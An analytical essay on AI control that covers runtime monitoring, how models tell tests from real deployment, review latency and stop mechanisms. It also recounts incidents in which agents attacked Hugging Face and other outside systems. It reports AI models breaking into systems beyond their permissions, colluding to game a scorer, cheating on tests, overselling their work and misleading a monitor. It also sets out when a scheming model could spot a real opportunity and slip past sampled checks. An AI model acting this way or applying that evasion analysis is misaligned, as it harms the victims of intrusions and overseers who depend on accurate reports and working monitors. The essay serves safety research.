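Developers would have to estimate *p* themselves. Carlsmith recommends stress-testing, in which a team of people or AIs tries to defeat the safeguards. To see whether an AI could escape by a route with five steps, the team could test each step separately so that no test ended in a real escape. But a failed attack is limited evidence, because even a team as capable as the AI could miss a plan that the AI would think of, and a less capable team could miss plans that only the AI could devise.

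### Mistakes that nobody notices

Even if runtime control works on moderately superhuman AI, it might not prevent the most likely disasters. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems. He considers estimates of 2 to 20 percent sensible for the chance that early transformative AI, which he imagines as roughly human-level, schemes successfully. But he thinks this early AI's most important job is to work out how to align superintelligence, and that it could fail at this without scheming.

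In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks an early AI to work out how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers don't notice, partly because nobody can safely test the solution by building a superintelligence. The company then builds one, believing it has solved the problem.

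Runtime control does little about this. Nothing in the episode looks like an attack, so nobody has a reason to stop the episode. If the model makes the same mistake in every sample, resampling repeats it. A monitor that looks for hidden plans will find nothing, because there is no hidden plan.

Redwood Research's own *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) makes this worry more plausible. It reports that current AIs oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, and alignment research would include many of those.

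Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had given a reasonable account of control's limitations, but had not convinced him that control should get less than about 20 percent of safety research effort. He thought preventing scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly good. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control. He wanted people to study the separate problem of getting useful research out of AIs that are not scheming as well.

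About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither he nor Shlegeris had seriously argued against the other's central belief. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Their disagreement matters less if the later danger is very large. If early systems carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and later ones carry a 99 percent risk, perfect control of the early systems would raise humanity's chance of surviving both from 0.9 percent to 1 percent. If the later risk is 50 percent, perfect control of the early systems would raise that chance from 45 percent to 50 percent. So control is worth much more if something else reduces the later risk, and supporters hope the controlled AIs will help do that.

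*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that each generation of AI could align a slightly more capable successor, so no AI would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. People might begin with an AI they could trust on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, then ask it to build one they could trust on 24-month tasks, and so on.

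Wentworth had already considered a chain of this kind and objected that every generation has to solve the problem for the next. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. A commenter on the response also objected that it assumes people can already tell whether an AI's alignment work is good. The response's author replied that the first trusted AI would not need to be much smarter than people or do much more work than people could evaluate.

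Much therefore depends on how well people can judge research they did not do themselves. Dai expects alignment to include philosophically confusing questions on which nobody could safely trust a controlled AI's work. Greenblatt thinks a lot of useful work avoids those questions. He also doubts that evaluation is as hard as Dai believes, and notes that people might need to supervise only a small share of the AI's outputs.

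But Wentworth's objection does not show that a moderately superhuman AI could defeat runtime control. A developer could use runtime control to prevent a takeover in every episode and still receive bad advice about what to build next.

### Uneven abilities

It is also unclear which AIs count as moderately superhuman. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris wrote that control techniques would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, "whatever that means". If the term means that people can still recognise an AI's harmful plans in time, an AI might qualify in most fields but not all. Carlsmith expects AIs' abilities to be "lopsided" and warns that some might devise undetectable plans before they are fully superintelligent.

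In a comment on *AI for AI safety*, Wentworth said that treating capability as a single quantity was an obvious oversimplification, though reasonable in a toy model. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simpler one. The simplification matters here because a developer who knows only an AI's average ability could miss the one ability that makes it dangerous.

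Cryptography is a recent example of how far ahead a single ability can get. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported improved attacks that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. The attacks were on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected any system in use.

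On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. They had planned to move their systems to newer standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

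The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they were always there. Cryptographers trust a system after repeated attempts to break it fail, which suggests that people had looked for such weaknesses and missed them. The discoveries are therefore good evidence that AIs can help find attacks people have not devised. They are not evidence of attacks people cannot recognise, because the researchers understood the results well enough to report them to the US government and start replacing their own systems.

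Those conditions were favourable, however, because the researchers were testing for exactly this ability and had the results in front of them. Recognising a weakness would be harder if a model found one and did not report it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, also explains that some results are much easier to check than others. Anyone can verify a complete attack on a weaker version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours. But verifying a small improvement in the speed of an attack may require a formal proof, and human experts often still have to check that it proves the right theorem.

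Uneven abilities can also make an AI look safer than it is. A developer might conclude that a model has no route to a takeover partly because they believe certain outside systems are secure. If the model is superhuman at breaking into those systems, its chance of success is higher than the developer thinks, even if it is unremarkable at everything else.

A takeover would probably require several abilities, and overseers might need to catch only one of the steps. Suppose a plan has four steps and overseers have an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one. The whole plan then gets past them about 6 percent of the time. If the AI is so good at one step that overseers can never catch it, the figure rises to 12.5 percent. A single extraordinary ability would be far more dangerous if it were enough for a takeover by itself.

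Whether a model is "moderately superhuman" therefore depends on the task and on the tools and time reviewers have, so the answer can change even if the model doesn't. A newly discovered weakness can give an AI an option that nobody had considered, and replacing the vulnerable systems can take that option away. Carlsmith's sweet spot allows for this, because he defines it by what AIs could achieve against existing countermeasures. But to know whether a model was in the sweet spot, a developer would have to test every ability that might matter, including some that nobody has thought to test.

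## Can a model work out its situation from one context?

An AI cannot deliberately use an opportunity it does not recognise. To act against its overseers at the right moment, a model has to know that it is an AI under oversight, that the current run is real and not a test, and that an attempt now would succeed. It can learn some of this in training, but it has to get the rest from the context of the run.

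| What the model must know | What training can supply | What the current context must supply |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI under oversight | Nearly all of it, since training text describes AI models, their developers and methods of oversight | Which safeguards apply to this run |
| This run is real | How common tests are and what they tend to be like | Evidence that this run is not one of them |
| An attempt now would succeed | General knowledge of computers, institutions and people | What the model can reach, who is watching and how fast they would respond |

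A reset doesn't remove a model's knowledge that it is an AI, but in each run the model has to work out again whether the situation is real and whether an attempt to evade control would succeed. A model running as an agent can investigate, but overseers can see or block each inquiry. A safeguard can also stop an attempt even if nothing in the context reveals that the safeguard exists.

A misaligned AI can pass tests without recognising them if it behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it recognises that a situation is real and its actions matter, as in a treacherous turn. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* points out that this can work even if real situations are only occasionally recognisable. The post also notes that "real" and "test" are imperfect categories, because a deployed AI may still face monitoring that leads to retraining, and some tests affect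 real users. It suggests that the question for the AI is closer to whether an action could backfire.

How often a model needs to work out its situation depends on what it is trying to do. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* points out that an AI that rarely recognizes an opportunity could still be dangerous if a single attempt would be enough. Sabotaging safety research would take more frequent attempts. But the essay also calls it quite plausible that some AIs that scheme in training would be so unlikely to ever attack that they would pose no risk.

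### How much a mind can infer from little evidence

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a fast and able mind could learn far more from a short context than people expect. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that encodes a message, and almost everyone capable of helping works on it. People discover that they live in a simulation run by much slower beings. They work out a great deal about the outside world from a few pictures, and take control of that world before the beings notice.

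Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message* that even Einstein, who used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, was far from the limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though not necessarily as its leading hypothesis.

The blogger titotal wrote a reply disputing this claim. A small amount of data fits many hypotheses, however able the reasoner. Three frames give three positions, just enough to calculate one acceleration. For a falling apple, the predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. The frames therefore can't favour either theory, and Newton's is simpler to write down and compute.

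Defenders of the claim reply that an ideal reasoner could compare every short computer program that might have produced the images. A program for general relativity is quite short, and a few images contain much more information than the program does. But the reasoner also has to work out that there is a camera, where it is and what it is pointing at, and many combinations of physical laws and circumstances could fit the images. Similarly, someone who had never heard of playing cards could not work out from five cards that a pack has 52.

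Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the right hypothesis, and a language model can do this more easily. Its training data probably includes discussions of treacherous turns, so it doesn't have to invent the idea that a run might be real and offer a chance to act. It also has far more information about people than the characters in the story had about the beings outside. This weakens the objection that the model has too little data about the world in general. But its training does not include the details of the current run, which it needs to tell a real opportunity from a copy.

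### The odds that an opportunity is real

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a run is real after the model has seen the context:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this context if real) / (chance of this context if a test)

Suppose that for every real opportunity to take power, developers run 1,000 tests that simulate one. Before the model considers the evidence, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the opportunity being real. To reach even odds, the model needs evidence that is 1,000 times as likely in a real opportunity as in a test. To be 90 percent confident, it needs evidence that is 9,000 times as likely, and to be 99 percent confident, 99,000 times.

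Those ratios require less evidence than they seem to. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is about ten bits of evidence, and 9,000 to 1 is about thirteen, while a long context can contain millions of bits. Three independent clues that each favoured "real" by ten to one would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against into even odds. But text that is equally likely in a test and in a real run provides no evidence. Although greater intelligence helps a model find differences between tests and reality, if a test reproduced the context of a real opportunity exactly, the ratio would be one, and even a superintelligence would be left with odds of 1,000 to 1 against.

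Protection depends on the number of convincing false opportunities to take power for each real one, not on the total number of tests. Real use may be far more common than testing, but most real conversations offer no such opportunity.

Tests that a model can easily recognise therefore provide very little protection. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. So it would classify 94.6 percent of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1 percent of traditional tests. A verdict of "real" would multiply the odds that a conversation is real by at least 86, so odds of 1,000 to 1 against would fall to about 12 to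 1 or lower.

Williams and colleagues also tried a more realistic test, deployment simulation, in which a model writes the next response to the beginning of a real conversation. The rates at which GPT-5.2 called these transcripts and real conversations tests were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. A verdict of "real" would then shift the odds that a conversation is real by a factor of about 1.1 at most. The table applies these figures to 1,000 tests for each real opportunity, on the assumption that the simulations are no easier to recognise than real use.

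| Mix of tests | Tests left per real opportunity after a "real" verdict | Chance that the opportunity is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traditional | 12 | 8% |
| 900 traditional, 100 realistic | 110 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 realistic | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the middle row, the 100 realistic tests provide almost all the protection. Even 8 percent might be too low for an AI to act on. The AI in the earlier example that defects only if its chance of success is above 30 percent would keep cooperating. The AI that got almost nothing from cooperating had a threshold of 2 percent, so it would act if it expected real attempts to succeed. But it would also attack in about 12 tests for each real attempt, so its developers would probably find out.

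These figures assume that developers can make false opportunities as realistic as ordinary conversations, which is difficult. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated version of a coding assistant at an AI company. They showed models one of its transcripts and one from a real coding session at the UK AI Security Institute, and asked which was more likely to be a test. When the simulated assistant had ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62 percent of the time. When the task gave it a chance to sabotage safety research, every model did better than chance.

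Souly and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to the tasks, which were unlike anything in the real sessions. That may not help an AI looking for a real opportunity, which would also be unusual and might look just as much like a test. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose exploiting this by making real use resemble safety tests. This changes the odds in the same way as making tests more realistic.

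### How well current models tell tests from real use

Several studies now measure this ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked up to five questions about whether it was a test, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would receive a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

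Neither Li and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues gave the same transcripts to people, so these results don't show whether the models are better at this than their overseers. Li and colleagues also found that part of a model's score depended on which AI had written the real transcripts, a distortion they could only partly correct. They also had to assume the models answered honestly.

A score of 0.89 is still far from what a model would need to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for tests and for real opportunities. The overall score then determines how many real opportunities would look convincing enough to overcome those odds.

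| Score | Real opportunities that reach even odds | Real opportunities that reach 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.09% | 0.0006% |
| 0.99 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 73% | 54% |

A model that waited until it was confident would miss almost every real opportunity at a score of 0.89, but would recognise about one in eight at 0.99. A seemingly small improvement could therefore remove most of the protection that tests provide. The real curves may well have different shapes, and an average score poorly describes the few extreme cases, which are all that a waiting AI needs.

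Models may also recognise a test without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of some runs designed to detect scheming. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason, mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of their cases, compared with 17.1 percent for an early version of Opus 4.5. But a model can notice more than it writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to the internal states of six openly available models could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale.

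Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although models trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving it the wrong purpose shifted its results in the opposite direction from giving it the right one.

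Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. With this line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

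Anthropic's own figures support this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

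Nearly all of this research is about whether models can recognise tests. Brazilek and Ornament note that nobody has rigorously measured whether models can confidently recognise real deployment, partly because any such measurement is itself a kind of test. The studies also do not cover whether a model can tell that an attempt to take power would succeed.

### Models that mistook the real world for a test

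Accidents have provided some evidence about real situations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's live database.

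The model had plenty of evidence that these systems were real. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the context, and the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions. When Anthropic replayed one decision with stronger evidence, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the live internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

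The model's judgement also depended on what it had already done. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share later fell almost to zero, then rose to about 40 percent after the harness compacted the context for the second time. A reset might have helped, since copies without the accumulated history interpreted the same evidence better. But a fresh context could also give a hostile model a clearer view of a real opportunity.

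An internal research model made a greater effort to find out where it was by running experiments to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a complete replica and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted at least one account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abandon its task, then also treated outside systems as part of the exercise.

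It is unclear how far these were honest mistakes. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers when questioned, and tools for reading its internal states gave weak evidence that it sometimes represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which would probably have missed the incident.

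Whatever the models believed, the incidents are evidence against assuming that current models will judge their situation correctly whenever the context contains enough information. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. A model that misjudges its situation can still do harm. False opportunities protect against an AI by relying on it to behave well when it suspects a test, but these models behaved worse because they treated their targets as part of one. Making real use look more like testing could therefore restrain a scheming model while making a reckless one more dangerous.

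The incidents are much weaker evidence about a superhuman AI that wanted to take power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models could continue with their tasks only if they regarded their targets as legitimate, which biased them towards that conclusion. An AI waiting for a real opportunity would have a strong reason to avoid that mistake. The copies of Mythos 5 also show that the problem was mainly how the model used its evidence, and a more capable successor might use it better. When Anthropic put newer models at key points in the same transcripts, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65 percent of answers for the Mythos 5 incident and 79 percent for the internal model's. Mythos 5 did so in no more than about 22 percent for either.

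## Can a stop arrive before the damage is done?

A model that correctly recognises a real opportunity still has to carry out its plan, and the developer can stop it if someone notices in time. Reviewers might fail to catch a harmful action in time because they can check only a few actions, look too late, or see the action without recognising that it is harmful.

### How many actions reviewers have to check

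Suppose reviewers check a random fraction *f* of an AI's actions, and recognise a harmful action with probability *d* when they check it. They then catch any given harmful action with probability *fd*. If a plan takes *n* harmful actions and the checks are independent, the chance that reviewers catch none of them is

(1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs five bad actions to escape from its developer's computers. If reviewers check one action in a thousand at random and always recognise a bad one, all five get past them 99.5 percent of the time. A plan that took 1,000 bad actions would get past the same reviewers only 37 percent of the time. Occasional random checks can therefore catch a long plan but are almost useless against a short one.

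| Share of actions checked (*f*) | Chance of recognising a harmful action (*d*) | A 5-action plan gets through | A 1,000-action plan gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 100% | 59% | practically 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 3% | practically 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 59% | practically 0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The chance of catching a plan of a given length depends only on the product *fd*, where *f* is the share of actions checked and *d* is the share of harmful actions that reviewers recognise when they check them. Reviewers who check everything but recognise one harmful action in a thousand do no better than perfect reviewers who check one action in a thousand. To catch a five-action plan 95 percent of the time, *fd* has to be about 45 percent. Perfect reviewers would have to check 45 percent of actions, and reviewers who recognise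 half of all harmful actions would have to check 90 percent. Reviewers who recognise less than about 45 percent would miss the target even if they checked everything.

Assuming independence overstates the reviewers' chance of catching a plan, because someone who falls for a disguise once will probably fall for it again. In the extreme case, reviewers either see through the whole plan or miss all of it. If they see through half of all plans, the other half get past them no matter how many actions each plan involves.

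However, reviewers can focus on suspicious actions instead of choosing at random. Carlsmith suggests a hierarchy in which checks that take few resources pass suspicious actions up for closer scrutiny. Suppose a monitoring program flags 90 percent of harmful actions and one harmless action in a thousand. If harmful actions are rare, people still read only about 0.1 percent of all actions, but they now see 90 percent of the harmful ones. If they recognise every harmful action they see, a plan that needs five harmful actions gets through once in 100,000 attempts. The calculation would not hold if the AI could predict what the program misses and choose its actions accordingly.

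Checking more actions can also make each check worse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. If a reviewer recognises 90 percent of the harmful actions they see when checking one action in ten, but only 9 percent when checking every action, they catch about 9 percent of all harmful actions either way.

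### How long a stop takes

When reviewers check actions after they take effect, a stop works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time until the irreversible step.

At ten actions a second, a 60-second delay lets 600 actions through. A five-action plan would take half a second, so no person could interrupt it once it had begun.

Delay also makes long plans harder to stop in time. Carlsmith points out that an AI that needs 1,000 bad actions could do them all in a short burst. At ten actions a second, the plan takes 100 seconds. Suppose only the last action is irreversible, and a stop takes effect 60 seconds after a check catches something. Reviewers then have to catch one of the first 400 actions. With perfect checks on one action in a thousand, the plan succeeds 67 percent of the time, up from 37 percent with no delay. If the delay is 100 seconds or longer, the plan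 always succeeds. For an AI that takes *r* actions a second and a delay of *L* seconds, the chance of success is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ⁻ʳᴸ as long as *rL* is less than *n*.

Ten actions a second is much faster than the best-documented real case. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that AI agents took against it between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, about three would get through in a minute. But the activity came in bursts, and the average covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

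A working stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The hazard was visible and the button worked, so almost all of the delay came from people not deciding to press it.

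Developers can act sooner by pausing a model first and investigating afterwards. OpenAI has partly adopted this approach since its agents carried out the July attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour could pass before the pause, enough time for about 160 actions at the average pace of the July attack, or 36,000 at ten a second. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

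Pausing first makes sense when the only harm from a false alarm is lost work. It is riskier when the agent is partway through something that cannot safely be stopped. Perez compares such cases to a process plant, where operators have to shut down equipment in the right sequence because an abrupt stop could cause an accident.

### Holding actions or reviewing them later

The developer can avoid the race by holding each action until someone approves it. However fast the AI plans, no action takes effect before then, so the delay *L* slows the AI down without giving it extra actions.

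Holding actions for review slows the agent down. Suppose an agent takes an action every six seconds and a review takes 30. Holding every action makes the agent six times slower. If an AI takes ten actions a second, the developer would need 300 reviewers working at once to keep up. But if the developer holds only the 2 percent of actions that are hardest to undo, the six-second agent needs an average of 6.6 seconds per action, which is only 10 percent slower. Selective holding therefore looks worthwhile, provided that the developer can tell which actions are hard to undo.

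Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She loses most of the benefit if she has to approve every reply, but she may notice a problem too late if she only reviews the secretary's overall behaviour from time to time. Approving replies one at a time might also fail to prevent some harms, because a series of replies could each look reasonable and still gradually reveal something confidential.

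They propose that she set rules, limits and escalation conditions in advance, then inspect the results and revise the rules. The secretary would interrupt her only when it met one of those conditions. This is a sensible way to choose which actions to hold, but she has to anticipate what might go wrong, which becomes harder if the AI can devise plans that people could not.

OpenAI offers something similar in Codex. In its "auto-review" mode, a second model reviews tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions. It either blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. The evaluations behind the July attack did not use this mode. OpenAI later tried it on records of some of the runs and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That is encouraging, but the agents in those runs were not trying to get past this reviewer.

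Carlsmith thinks that enough trusted AI labour could greatly reduce both scarcity and latency. With enough computing power to run many fast reviewers, a developer could check every output before it took effect, without waiting for a person. In the formula, *f* would rise to 1 and *L* would no longer give the AI extra actions. But *d* would not automatically improve, because a thousand copies of a reviewer that cannot understand a plan could all approve it. Extra computing power might raise *d* somewhat if the reviewers examined each action for longer or from several angles, but it would not by itself enable them to recognise superhuman strategies.

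Reviewing actions later works badly when a single action does the harm. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but stopping the model even two seconds after the submission could not have unsent it. Anthropic would have had to hold the submission or prevent the model from reaching the site.

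### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied how often anything stops an AI system while it is doing harm. Perez took 1,480 incidents, dated 2003 to 2026, from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the AI system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements under rules fixed before that stage began, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

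Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from automatic cutoffs inside the system, and the other 209 came from companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers. Stops by these organizations can take a long time compared with the speed of a computer program. Microsoft acted quickly when its chatbot Tay began producing racist posts in 2016, but still took up to a day to take it offline.

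Perez judged that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents where none occurred. In 340 of them, someone could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, nobody had put one in place. For most systems, this was because nobody had the authority to require a stop, but for agents it was usually because the technology was missing.

| Type of system | Incidents with a stop | Stop absent for lack of legal or institutional authority | Stop absent for lack of technology |
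|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 32% | 5 | 30 |

These figures are weaker evidence about language-model agents than they appear. Perez counts self-driving vehicles and patrolling robots as agents, and of the 30 agentic cases in the last column, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Perez classed the system as resisting a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents, and neither system resembles an AI that plans around its overseers. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer. The other was the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

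The 80 percent figure also doesn't measure how likely an attempted stop is to fail, because the database records things that went wrong, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to appear in it. The database does include near-harms, but nobody knows what share of the entries they make up.

Some of the coding was uncertain too. The two models agreed about what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but about feasibility in only 60 percent. They were also less consistent about how autonomous a system was, which matters for the comparison in the table. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and found that five needed correcting. The large share of incidents attributed to missing authority also depends partly on a decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the main problem is that nobody can reliably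 screen such content would count many of those incidents as technical gaps.

The study is better evidence about institutions than about AI that resists control. It shows that people often lack a usable way to stop a system, or fail to use one, even when the system doesn't resist.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what they did. Greenblatt of Redwood and two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

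OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, with some safeguards turned off to measure what its models could do. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the automated scorer.

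OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access to the service. It took the service offline that day, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

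Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting its security data helped to flag the compromise. The agents had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, over a weekend, when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they say would usually take days. The commercial models they tried first had refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company switched to an openly available model it could run itself.

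Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI received a new alert about attacks on its internal systems and began to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

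| What happened | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: alert about agents' activity at OpenAI | Staff let the run continue | No stop |
| 11 July: agents get into Hugging Face's systems | 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off access | About two and a half days |
| 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off access | 20 July: OpenAI connects the attack to its agents | A week |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | 17:37 UTC: OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
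| 19 July: alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | 29 July: OpenAI shuts down the last version of the model family that it reports finding | Ten days |

Noticing the problem and deciding what to do took most of this time. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running, and OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were responsible. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's infrastructure six days later.

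Between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. After ending the runs, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild the compromised computers.

OpenAI thinks its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alert probably would have helped, but staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, responders had an alert, knew which test was involved, and still let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause whatever they cannot explain, and this change is therefore at least as important as the better monitoring.

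### Did the attack test control of a single episode?

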